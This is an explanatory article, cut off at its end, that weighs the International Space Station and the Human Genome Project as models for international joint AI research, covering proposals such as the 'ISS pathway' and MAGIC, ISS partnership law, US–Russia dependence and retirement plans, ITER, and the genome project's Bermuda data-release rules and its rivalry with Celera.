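# The International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as models for joint AI development

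## How the two projects entered the debate on joint AI research

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built and operate together. They began assembling it in 1998, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. A treaty among the governments, the Intergovernmental Agreement of 1998, sets the terms of the partnership.

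The Human Genome Project (HGP) was a public effort to read the sequence of human DNA, and ran from 1990 to 2003. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, started it, and laboratories in five other countries later joined. Under the Bermuda Principles, agreed in 1996, the sequencing centres published their data quickly and freely.

Writers who want states to develop artificial intelligence together often cite the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as evidence that it can work. They have in mind a joint research institution, through which several states pool money, staff or equipment to reach a shared technical goal. The most familiar example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Another is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France.

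### Why anyone wants one for AI

One reason for proposing joint AI research is the fear of a race. A state or company that fears coming second may skimp on safety, and *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) warns that a race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end in disaster for this reason. AGI here means AI that matches capable people at nearly all intellectual work. If the main competitors all worked on one project, the argument goes, nobody would have to hurry.

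Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that CERN, the ISS and ITER all needed equipment too expensive for any university and for some countries, so states paid for it jointly. The computing clusters that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, might justify the same arrangement. They also note that all three projects brought geopolitical rivals together, and they sketch how an AI project could gradually build trust between rivals. Each country raises its contribution in steps and checks whether the others match it. The more a country has put into the shared project, the less likely it is to be hiding a second one of similar size. Sastry and colleagues are still wary of the idea, since in the worst case an oppressive government could end up controlling the single organisation that controls the technology.

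Safety research is hard to fund because a method that makes AI more reliable benefits everybody, whoever paid for it. Each developer is therefore tempted to let others pay. A joint project would collect contributions from all developers. Rivals might also find safety research an easier place to start cooperating, though Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both the benefits and the national-security risks of cooperating vary by research area.

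### The review that lists them

The ISS and the HGP appear together as models for AI in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) from the Institute for Law & AI. The review maps proposals for new international AI bodies. It covers 49 proposals, 35 existing or past institutions that the proposals commonly cite, and 24 other institutions that seemed promising but had received little attention.

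They sorted all this by the job the new body would do, which gave them seven models:

- building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions, where the usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency
- keeping international relations stable and responding to emergencies
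- international joint research
- distributing benefits or access

They name CERN, ITER, the ISS and the HGP as the common examples of joint research. They also include a more drastic variant, an international monopoly, in which the members forbid everyone else to do the same work.

Maas and Villalobos do little more than list the ISS and the HGP. They do not examine how either project made decisions, why its partners kept working together, or whether the same reasons would apply to AI. This is not a fault in a catalogue, but it means the review offers no analysis to support the ISS model.

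Maas and Villalobos found few sustained critiques of the joint-research model. They also found that most proposals, across all seven models, were too vague about the features an institution would need. The two findings are probably connected, because a proposal is hard to critique if it leaves out who votes, who pays and who may use the results.

They also warn against analogies with organisations that states founded decades ago. Governments now tend to stretch existing rules or adapt existing bodies before they create new ones, and the United States has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. The warning applies to both projects, since the HGP dates from 1990 and the space station treaty from 1998.

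### What the proposals would do

The most modest proposals would share safety research and leave AI development to the companies already doing it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an AI Safety Project with large computing resources, its own engineers, and access to companies' models by agreement. They model it on CERN and ITER, which are collaborations between governments, but would also open it to companies and civil society groups because many of the people who understand AI safety work there. They expected governments already worried about AI risk, such as the American and British ones, to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups and widen the membership later.

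Giving researchers access to models is difficult because someone who can study a model closely may be able to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse access, and there is also a public reason if the model is dangerous. Ho and colleagues suggest matching access to the task. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through the same kind of interface that customers use. Research into a model's inner workings needs the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the newest systems, and they propose dual appointments as a partial remedy. They leave open whether such a project is the best way to make progress on safety.

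Other proposals cover AI research in general. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues proposed a UN AI Research Organization (UNAIRO) to a panel the UN Secretary-General set up in 2018. UNAIRO would build AI in the public interest, for instance to help meet international targets, and might also do basic research on AI techniques under careful conditions.

The proposed Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) would have a narrower membership. A US government commission recommended it in 2021, and Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues set out a design the following year in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. An American university would host the institute, the US National Science Foundation would lead on the American side, and member governments would fund it jointly under a founding agreement. The case for it is partly economic, since members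 would share costs, data and expertise. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that research papers with authors in several countries are more often highly cited, especially when four or more countries take part. This correlation may arise because strong teams find foreign partners more easily. MAIRI would admit only "like-minded" allies, and one of its stated aims is to reinforce American leadership. It would therefore not bring rivals together, the feature of the space station that Sastry and colleagues single out.

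The most far-reaching proposals call for a monopoly. Maas and Villalobos report that Daniel Dewey has suggested a joint international project with sole control of hazardous AI development. His precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. Dewey concedes that the idea may be politically intractable.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives a more detailed plan. MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation and require cloud-computing companies to block them. The suggested threshold was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which many commercial models have since passed. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing systems with designs they could prove safe, then extend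 those designs slowly, stopping if the proof failed. The most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Members would share the benefits, though not necessarily the research. The rest of the plan depends on the ban, but the paper sets aside whether states would agree to it.

CERN has been used as an example of both closed and open research. Hausenloy and colleagues mention it as a place that keeps control of a technology by concentrating the equipment. Philipp Slusallek, who directs research at a German AI centre, wants a "CERN for AI" in which data and knowledge flow freely between collaborators. Naming a precedent therefore settles very little about how a joint project should be designed.

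### The ISS pathway

Two proposals rest on the ISS and the HGP. The first, by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, starts from the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Several spacefaring states later built a station together while still running national programmes. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy treat the station as the model case of successful cooperation and call their plan for AI the "ISS pathway".

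The first step is a Benevolent AGI Treaty, which every UN member would ratify. Its suggested foundation is the 23 Asilomar principles, a statement on AI research from a 2017 conference. A dedicated UN agency would then run the project. Countries would supply resources and invest equitably, and the agency would build the world's first and only AGI, with safety constraints at every level. The result would be a global public good, with its risks and benefits spread equally.

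In support, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cite a game-theoretic model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which cooperation between teams improves safety. In the same model, however, the danger grows as teams know more about each other's work. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy answer that this holds only if nations are seeking an advantage over one another, and that an open effort for global welfare would avoid the problem. But this assumes that the treaty has already ended that rivalry, and the model still applies if a government signs while hoping to get ahead.

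Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's argument relies little on the station. They give it a few sentences and one citation, to a 2005 article in a space journal, and don't discuss how the partners divide costs or settle disputes. The comparison also fits badly in one important way. The station's partners kept their national space programmes, as Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy say, whereas a project to build the *only* AGI requires everyone to give up separate work on it. They say the treaty would leave "no room for monopolies", by which they seem to mean that no country or company could own the result, but the plan is still a monopoly in the sense that Maas and Villalobos use.

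They acknowledge that an international AGI programme would first need better coordination than the ISS has. Since that does not exist, they offer a fallback, a global watchdog that would track state and corporate AGI programmes and have legal power to freeze or end unlawful ones. They think states are less likely to create the watchdog than the joint project, because it is easier to bring people together to do something than to set up a group that tells everyone else to stop. This is plausible, but having only one AGI requires prohibiting others as well as building the joint one, so their pathway does not avoid the harder task.

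Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a much more modest project based on another space venture. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would be a US-led body modelled on Intelsat, the international venture behind the first global communications satellite network, and would share benefits broadly with non-members. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares this kind of project with a UN-led one. In this comparison, the US-led project would be more feasible and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. It would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose absence could bring back the race.

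### A genome project for AI

Lilian Coral (2024) makes the fullest case for the HGP as a model, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. She criticizes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which she argues has pushed governments to hoard AI. She wants them to look instead to genetic sequencing, which also frightened people but which governments developed in the open.

Coral argues from the HGP that the United States can lead and still collaborate, so Washington should house AI in a department able to drive international cooperation and hold the budget for a global effort. She wants governments and industry to hold a meeting like the one in Bermuda, to agree on rules for releasing new large language models and on how to keep them open and limit harm. She also wants Congress to fund a programme in which universities, national laboratories and companies work with partner institutions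 in the global North and South to produce an open, public language model for civic institutions. She would keep the HGP's practice of reserving up to five percent of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions.

To justify the spending, she cites a return of 141 to 1, based on $3.8 billion from Congress between 1988 and 2003 and an economic impact of $796 billion. Such totals include the activity of a whole industry, some of which would have grown up anyway, and they cannot be used to measure what international cooperation added. Her account also makes the history look smoother than it was. She credits governments with the Bermuda agreement, which the sequencing centres made, and describes the company Celera's sequencing programme as complementary to the public one, when it was a rival.

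Coral grants that the comparison is imperfect, since AI lacks the defined endpoint that the HGP had, and much of the technology has already been released, so any rules will come late. Even so, her proposal relies less on its precedent than the ISS pathway does, because a public model could exist alongside commercial ones and succeed without anyone having to stop work.

### How many countries took part

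Maas and Villalobos report, without endorsing it, the view of some writers that an AI collaboration should include all members of the United Nations from the start. These writers hope this would make conflict less likely. They cite the ISS and the HGP as precedents, but neither project began with all UN members.

Few of the world's countries took part in either project. Fifteen governments signed the space station's Intergovernmental Agreement, at a time when the United Nations had 185 members: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states. The HGP began as an American project, and its sequencing centres were in six countries, which Coral lists as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and China.

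Universal membership might still lower the risk of conflict, but these two projects are not evidence that it would. They also set no precedent for the membership of a UN agency of the kind that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose. Their membership is closer in size to the small groups of states behind MAIRI, but the station partnership includes Russia and the genome project included China, and a group of like-minded democracies would probably admit neither country.

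## How the space station partnership works, and how ITER differs

The United States originally planned the space station without Russia. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed station and invited America's friends and allies to join. Canada, Japan and members of the European Space Agency (ESA) accepted, and in 1988 they signed a first agreement with the United States. The Soviet Union had its own station, Mir, and Reagan's administration wanted the Western station, which it named Freedom, partly as a response.

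### Why the partners invited Russia

By 1993 NASA had spent billions of dollars on successive designs for Freedom without launching anything, and in June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Russia had a working station, Mir, and more experience of long missions than any other country, but after the Soviet collapse it could not afford to build Mir's successor. The existing partners met in Paris that October to consider an American proposal to bring Russia in. They attributed the opportunity to "a dramatically changed international situation" in ESA's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993). They announced a formal invitation on 6 December in the White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* (1993), and Russia accepted eleven days later.

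The US government also worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers might take their missile skills abroad. NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services in fiscal years 1994 to 1997. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) called this by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia's government and private organisations. The office, which advised Congress, expected the purchases to discourage engineers from leaving by keeping them employed at home.

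Missile exports were the other concern. Russia had contracted to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States had imposed sanctions over the deal in 1992. In September 1993 Russia and the United States signed a memorandum on the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier states restrict such exports. An American official quoted in *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (Pitts, 1993) took the memorandum as a sign that Russia would be a reliable partner on nonproliferation. *Russian American Space Cooperation* (Pike, 1993) describes the merger of the two station programmes as explicitly conditional on Russia complying with missile-export norms.

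It is hard to know how much the station contributed to these goals. Two research centres assessed the political effects at a workshop with specialists on Russia in December 2000, held for George Washington University's *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight*. The organisers thought it difficult, though not impossible, to separate those effects from everything else happening in Russia.

The two countries had tried to cooperate in space for more than thirty years, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that political and military competition had severely limited what they could do. They built a station together only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia needed money. Because the partnership began after the race had ended, it is weak support for the "ISS pathway" to AGI, in which a joint project is supposed to prevent a race.

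The United States took a considerable risk because it could not finish the station without the Russian modules and had little money to replace them. Russia's service module, Zvezda, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late. The rocket carried a large Pizza Hut logo because the company had helped pay for the launch, according to The Moscow Times' *US-Russian Relations on the High Frontier*.

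### Who controls what

Fifteen governments signed the Intergovernmental Agreement (1998), published in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad*. They form five partners, because the eleven European states act as one. Under the Agreement, NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other four partners, such as the *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with ESA. Europe and Russia have no equivalent memorandum with each other. More detailed working arrangements come under the memoranda.

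The space station partners call their relationship a "genuine partnership", but they accept the "lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". NASA integrates the whole station, sets the overall safety requirements and coordinates operations. The agencies try to decide by consensus in joint boards. If they cannot agree, the memoranda generally let the board's NASA chair decide.

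Each partner nevertheless keeps control of what it builds. It registers its modules as space objects, owns them, and has jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens anywhere on board. A Japanese astronaut in the American laboratory remains under Japanese jurisdiction. If that astronaut injured an American, Japan would have the first opportunity to prosecute. The United States could prosecute if Japan agreed, or if Japan failed to promise within 90 days of consultations to refer the case to its prosecutors.

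The partners also handle intellectual property by module. For patent purposes, an invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered it. Work in Japan's laboratory therefore falls under Japanese patent law, even when an American does it. Any European partner state may treat work in the European laboratory as done on its own territory.

Engineers need to know how the modules connect, so the partners normally exchange data on interfaces and safety without restriction. They don't have to teach one another how to build a space station. An agency may put conditions on detailed design and manufacturing data, such as requiring the recipient to use it only for the station, and no government has to hand over anything that its own export laws forbid. In 1998 these rules allowed Russia and the United States to join their hardware while keeping much of their rocket technology to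 themselves.

The partners also agreed not to sue each other over most accidents. If a Russian cargo ship damaged an American module, the United States would normally bear its own loss. Each government must also get its contractors to accept the same rule. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property claims, or claims by injured people and the families of those killed. Without the waiver, a small contributor could have had to pay for damage to equipment worth far more than its own.

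Any state may leave with one year's written notice. Only Canada, if it leaves, must let the Americans keep using its equipment, along with drawings, software and spare parts, in return for compensation. Russia has no such obligation under the Agreement, although the station would be much harder to run without Russia's Zvezda module than without Canada's robotic arm. All the financial promises also depend on each country's legislature approving the money. If consultation doesn't settle a dispute, the partners may try mediation or arbitration, but only if they agree to it. These terms make it fairly easy to leave, so the partners must have stayed mostly for other reasons.

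### Paying with hardware

The partners contribute mostly in kind, providing hardware or services instead of cash. The Agreement commits them to keeping payments between them to a minimum and using barter where they can. Each government can therefore spend most of its contribution on its own companies, which makes the spending easier to defend at home.

A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a share that goes to the partners supplying its power, cooling, transport and other services. Russia keeps its modules for itself. On the rest of the station, the usual figures for shared resources such as electricity and crew time are 76.6 percent for the United States, 12.8 percent for Japan, 8.3 percent for Europe and 2.3 percent for Canada.

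Europe built the Columbus laboratory and keeps 51 percent of its experiment space, while NASA gets 46.7 percent and Canada 2.3 percent. NASA launched Columbus on the space shuttle, largely in exchange for two connecting modules that the European Space Agency had European companies build. Europe also owed 8.3 percent of the station's common running costs. It covered this share by launching five cargo ships between 2008 and 2014, and later by supplying service modules for Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon.

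Canada has no laboratory on the station. It supplied the large robotic arm that helped assemble the station and now moves equipment outside, and in return it gets 2.3 percent of the other partners' laboratories and of the shared resources. Because its share is so small, a Canadian astronaut gets a long stay on board only once every several years.

The station is expensive even though the partners barter. Estimates of its total cost usually exceed $100 billion, most of it paid by the United States, and NASA still spends roughly $3 billion a year running and supplying it. Under barter, the partners also have to agree on what a laboratory, a launch or an hour of an astronaut's time is worth, and they had to settle much of this before they knew what the hardware would cost.

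### Why Russia and the United States could not easily separate

The station flies about 400 kilometres up, where traces of atmosphere slow it down, so it gradually sinks unless an engine pushes it back up. Under the Agreement's annex, Russia and Europe, but not the United States, were to provide craft for this job. Europe's cargo ships stopped flying in 2014, which left most of the work to Russia's engines and Progress cargo ships.

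The Russian side also depends on the Americans. American solar arrays supply much of its electricity, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without burning fuel. When the gyroscopes reach their limit, Russian thrusters take over for a while.

Each side has at times depended more on the other. After the shuttle retired in 2011, Russia's Soyuz was the only way to reach the station until SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, and Russia steadily raised the price it charged NASA for seats. In 2012, Russia's mission control lost contact with its spacecraft when a construction worker cut a cable, and it relied on American communications, The Moscow Times reports.

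Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the arrangement under far more strain. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, responded to new American sanctions by asking who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if cooperation ended. He later threatened to withdraw unless the sanctions were lifted. Meanwhile the crews kept working, and in March an American astronaut came home on a Soyuz as planned. The Kremlin removed Rogozin in July, and on the same day the two agencies announced that they would exchange seats on their spacecraft. His successor soon said that Russia would leave "after 2024", but Russia never gave the required one year's formal notice, and in 2023 it committed to stay until 2028.

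Technical dependence is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. ESA's ExoMars rover also relied on Russia, for its launch and its landing platform, and ESA ended that partnership within months of the invasion. The rover could wait in storage for years, while the station had people on board and needed Russian and American controllers every day. Russia also had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, so leaving would have meant giving up human spaceflight until it could build a new station.

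The Americans have since become less dependent on the Russian segment. In June 2022 an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit, and SpaceX's Dragon has done so since late 2024. Neither spacecraft yet replaces everything the Russian segment does.

Air leaks have caused a more recent dispute. In 2019 engineers noticed air escaping from a small tunnel at the back of Zvezda, probably through microscopic cracks, and repeated repairs have not stopped the leak. On 5 June 2026 Roscosmos planned a more extensive repair, and NASA ordered its astronauts to shelter in a docked Dragon in case they had to evacuate. Roscosmos then decided only to take measurements, and the astronauts soon came out. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (Billings, 2026) suggests that the agencies may have misunderstood each other. *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks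 worsen on International Space Station* (Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, 2026) describes a disagreement about how to repair the cracks. Roscosmos had the main say over the repair because Zvezda is a Russian module, but every partner could have lost the station in a sudden failure.

### China's separate station

China has never been a partner. The Agreement lets other ESA members join later but makes no such provision for other countries, so admitting China would require all the governments in the partnership to agree to and ratify an amendment. Even an experiment by a country outside the partnership needs the consent of every partner.

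In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China's government or Chinese companies without special permission, and it has renewed the ban in later spending laws. Supporters of the ban, known as the Wolf Amendment, feared that China would acquire technology with military uses and objected to the country's human rights record.

China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and has kept a crew there since June 2022. It had approved a plan for a station in 1992, before the American law, so the law did not cause this. But neither the law nor the international station stopped China from building its own, and the partnership has never included China, one of today's two leading space powers.

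American politicians now use competition with China as a reason to keep the International Space Station running. In its summary of a bill on NASA's future, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) warns, "If America hesitates, China will fill the void". It also proposes keeping the station until 2032 so that the United States always has people in orbit.

### How the partners plan to end it

As of late 2026, the station's retirement date was still not settled. Europe, Japan and Canada had committed to take part until 2030, and US law also let NASA operate the station until then. A Senate committee bill would extend the US date to 30 September 2032 while NASA moves its work to commercial stations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act*.

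Russia took longer to agree to 2030. In August 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, still said joint operations would end in 2028. He announced an extension to 2030 in July 2026, after a Soyuz delivered two Russians and an American to the station, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Neither side signed anything at the time, as Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026) reported.

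In October, Denis Manturov, a Russian first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of parliament that Russia was discussing with its partners extending the station's operation to 2032. He said Russia still planned to start assembling its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). If Russia succeeds in building that station, it will no longer need the shared one to keep its cosmonauts flying.

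The partners cannot just abandon the station, because large pieces would survive an uncontrolled fall and could hit inhabited areas. NASA has given SpaceX an $843 million contract for a modified Dragon to steer the station down, with six times the usual fuel and four times the usual power. A Roscosmos representative told Sputnik that two Russian Progress ships would help and that the partners had broadly approved the joint plan (*俄"进步"号飞船和美国USDV航天器将共同引导国际空间站降轨*, 2026). In August 2026 NASA and Roscosmos still had to sign an agreement dividing responsibility for the operation.

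Under that plan, the station would start its descent in 2028 and take about two years to come down. However, *МКС может быть затоплена в 2031-2032 годах* (Rutkovskaya, 2026) reports that in October Bakanov gave a later date, 2031 or 2032, for sinking it in the ocean. There is no plan for a joint successor. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has discussed common technical standards with the Russians, but these would be for separate future stations.

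### ITER shares more and has taken longer

The ITER fusion project includes both Russia and China, along with the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The founding agreement they signed in 2006 created an international organisation with its own staff, which answers to a council of all seven members. The space station, by contrast, relies on NASA to lead. Europe, as host, pays about 45 percent of ITER's construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent. A member cannot withdraw during the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction.

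Like the station's partners, ITER's members contribute mainly in kind. But every member wants to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided even single components between them. European and Korean companies, for example, make different sections of the same steel vacuum vessel. Each member can also use the intellectual property that the others develop for the project in its own public fusion research, including research towards a national reactor. This gives members more access to each other's work than the station's module-by-module rule does, but dividing components means that parts made on different continents have to fit together to within millimetres.

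ITER's parts have not always fitted together. In 2006 the members hoped to start the machine in 2016, at a construction cost of about €5 billion. By 2016 they had moved the start to 2025. Engineers then found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sections did not match well enough to weld, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion. Estimates of the total cost now exceed €20 billion, but nobody has an exact figure because each member pays for its own components at its own prices. Dividing the work explains only some of the delays, because a reactor of this kind would have been difficult for one country too, and the pandemic added to them. Russia stayed in ITER after 2022, and the following year a large magnet it had built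 arrived in France.

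## How the Human Genome Project shared its data and met a commercial rival

Laboratories in the HGP got their money from funders in their own countries and coordinated the work through meetings and, later, weekly telephone calls. The project had no treaty, common budget or council of member states. By 2001 about twenty centres in six countries had contributed to a draft of the human genome, which is roughly three billion bases (the chemical letters of DNA) long.

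### Two funders and five large centres

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data-sharing rules, adds that the two could have sequenced the whole genome without partners.

In 1999 the project's leaders concentrated the work in four American centres and the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which the Wellcome Trust funded. The rival company, Celera, downloaded the public sequence in September 2000. *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, by Venter, Adams and colleagues, lists how much of it came from each centre. By its figures, the five large centres had produced about 83 percent and Japan's RIKEN institute nearly 5 percent. Many smaller contributors, including the French, German and Chinese centres,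 had produced the rest.

Centres divided the genome by announcing on a public index which regions they planned to sequence. To discourage them from claiming more than they could finish, the 1997 planning meeting limited each centre's claims to about three times what it had released the year before. The centres also agreed to swap raw data and reassemble one another's sequence to check for mistakes.

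Some historians doubt that the Human Genome Project (HGP) was a single international project from the start. For most of the 1990s the name usually meant the American programme, the only national one that set out to map and sequence the whole genome. The British government's programme, which began in 1989, a year before the American one, paid medical geneticists to work on the regions that interested them. Germany, France and Japan started funding large-scale human sequencing only in the mid-1990s, and China joined in 1999. The HGP is therefore better evidence that countries will join an existing project than that they will start one together.

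### The cost and the ethics programme

In 1990 the two American agencies, NIH and the Department of Energy, planned to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. NIH later put the American total at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, roughly equivalent to the $3.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation, that Coral cites. Both figures include new technology and work on other species, but not the Wellcome Trust's spending. The first draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide.

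The planners set aside 3 percent of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions and raised the share to 5 percent in 1992. In *Twenty-five years of big biology*, Green, Watson and Collins, who had all directed NIH's genome institute, call this the largest investment ever made in bioethics research. They say little about what the research achieved.

The programme's clearest influence was probably on American law. In 1995 a working group attached to it recommended that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse people cover or set their premiums. Congress included a limited version of this recommendation in an insurance law the following year. In 2008, five years after the project ended, it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which also applies to employers but does not cover life insurance. Many people outside the programme had campaigned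 for these laws, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

### What the centres agreed in Bermuda

Biologists normally released their data when they published a paper, and some kept it from competitors even after that. In 1992 NIH and the Department of Energy told the scientists they funded to release genome data within six months. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis already released theirs much faster. They were sequencing the genome of a nematode worm together, and by 1995 they were posting even unfinished sequence on their laboratories' websites.

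In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about fifty scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the human sequencing. Sulston and Waterston proposed that everyone adopt their practice. By the last session Sulston had written a statement on a whiteboard, with these main terms:

- Centres would automatically release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably every day.
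- They would send finished sequence, with notes on the genes it contained, to the public databases immediately.
- All of it would be free and in the public domain, for commercial development as well as research.

The size threshold was a check on quality. Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so a computer had to join overlapping reads into longer stretches, and the shortest stretches were the least reliable. The 1997 meeting raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined "finished" sequence as 99.99 percent accurate. In 1998 the project extended the rules to the other species it was sequencing.

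Sulston and Waterston wanted daily release partly for practical reasons. Centres could see what the others had done and avoid repeating it, and everyone could check whether a laboratory was producing what it had promised. Daily release also prevented the large centres from studying the sequence privately before anyone else saw it. Many of those present wanted to stop companies and universities from patenting stretches of DNA whose function nobody knew.

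### How the funders enforced the rules

Attendees at the Bermuda meeting approved the principles by a show of hands, but they voted as individuals, so the vote was not binding. The principles became binding when funders wrote them into grants. The Wellcome Trust did so in 1996, and in April of that year NIH required its sequencing centres to release data "as rapidly as possible".

NIH could not simply forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities patent inventions they make with federal money. The Act allows an agency to claim an exception in special circumstances, but NIH never did. It told its grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings. Maxson Jones and colleagues find that the centres seem to have complied voluntarily.

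Daily release also made such patents harder to get, because an applicant cannot claim something already public as new. But anyone who worked out what a gene did could still try to patent it in the United States until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural DNA cannot be patented. Some of the project's own laboratories obtained patents on genetic material.

The rules were harder on countries other than the United States. American inventors had a year after publication to apply for a patent at home, but many other countries allowed no such delay. A German laboratory that released a sequence overnight might therefore lose a patent that an American laboratory could still get.

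Germany's research ministry had also promised a group of German companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy warned the ministry in a letter that Germany would not really be taking part in the project if it kept this restriction. By the next Bermuda meeting the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and agreed to comply through an unwritten understanding, while China had to accept the rules before it could join. The partners complied largely because they wanted to stay in a project that could go on without them.

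Several leading scientists objected too. Maynard Olson, an American gene mapper, boycotted the 1996 meeting. He supported open data, but thought laboratories needed more than a day to find out whether their machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then at a non-profit institute in Maryland, accepted that some centres might release data nightly but opposed requiring every centre to do so.

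Many centres missed the 24-hour target. A month before the Bermuda meeting, even the Sanger Centre was releasing unfinished data weekly, and in 1997 some centres released data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that daily release was partly an aspiration and that this flexibility helped the principles to last. Most centres still released their data well before publication.

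### Celera's challenge

In May 1998, Venter and Perkin-Elmer, whose Applied Biosystems division made sequencing machines, announced that they would form a company to sequence the human genome in three years, far more cheaply than the public project. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of important genes. It also promised to publish its data every three months.

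Some Americans asked why taxpayers should keep paying for the public project, and a House of Representatives committee held a hearing on the question in June. Collins told the committee that nothing bound Celera to its promise and that its shareholders might change their minds. Congress kept funding the project. Celera never made the quarterly releases. Venter and colleagues explain that it had stopped producing the interim assemblies it planned to publish.

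The two sides also used different methods. The public project used clone-by-clone sequencing, in which scientists first cut the DNA into pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 bases and copied them in bacteria. They mapped where these pieces overlapped, chose a set that covered the genome, and then broke up and sequenced each piece separately. Mapping took extra work, but a mistake in assembling one piece could not spread far. The method also suited an international project, since centres could take different pieces or whole chromosomes.

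Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which skips the map. Its scientists broke up the entire genome at once, read the fragments and used a computer to find overlaps. About half the human genome consists of repeated sequences, so two fragments may match even though they come from different places. Celera therefore read both ends of fragments about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases long. Because the approximate distance between the two ends was known, the computer could use it to help link the sequences on either side of a repeat. Celera did all its sequencing in one building, so it did not need to divide the genome among laboratories.

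The public project responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to produce a rough draft first, with lower coverage and more gaps. The publicly sequenced share of the genome rose from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly fifteen months. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* credits Celera with a substantial part of this acceleration. The rivalry changed the timetable, but both sides also bought the same new Applied Biosystems sequencing machine, which would have sped up the public project anyway.

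Patrinos negotiated a truce between Collins and Venter. On 26 June 2000 they stood beside President Clinton at the White House to announce that they had surveyed the whole genome, while Prime Minister Tony Blair joined from London. The two projects had agreed to share the credit but did not merge their data. The following February the public project published its draft in *Nature* and Celera published its own in *Science*.

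Journals normally expected authors to put their sequences in a public database, but *Science* let Celera keep its data on the company's own website. Academic and non-profit researchers could see the data for free and patent what they discovered without owing Celera anything. But most users who wanted more than a million bases needed an expensive subscription.

### What the public data was worth to Celera

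Celera, like everyone else, could download the public project's sequence without paying. A short calculation gives an idea of how much this helped.

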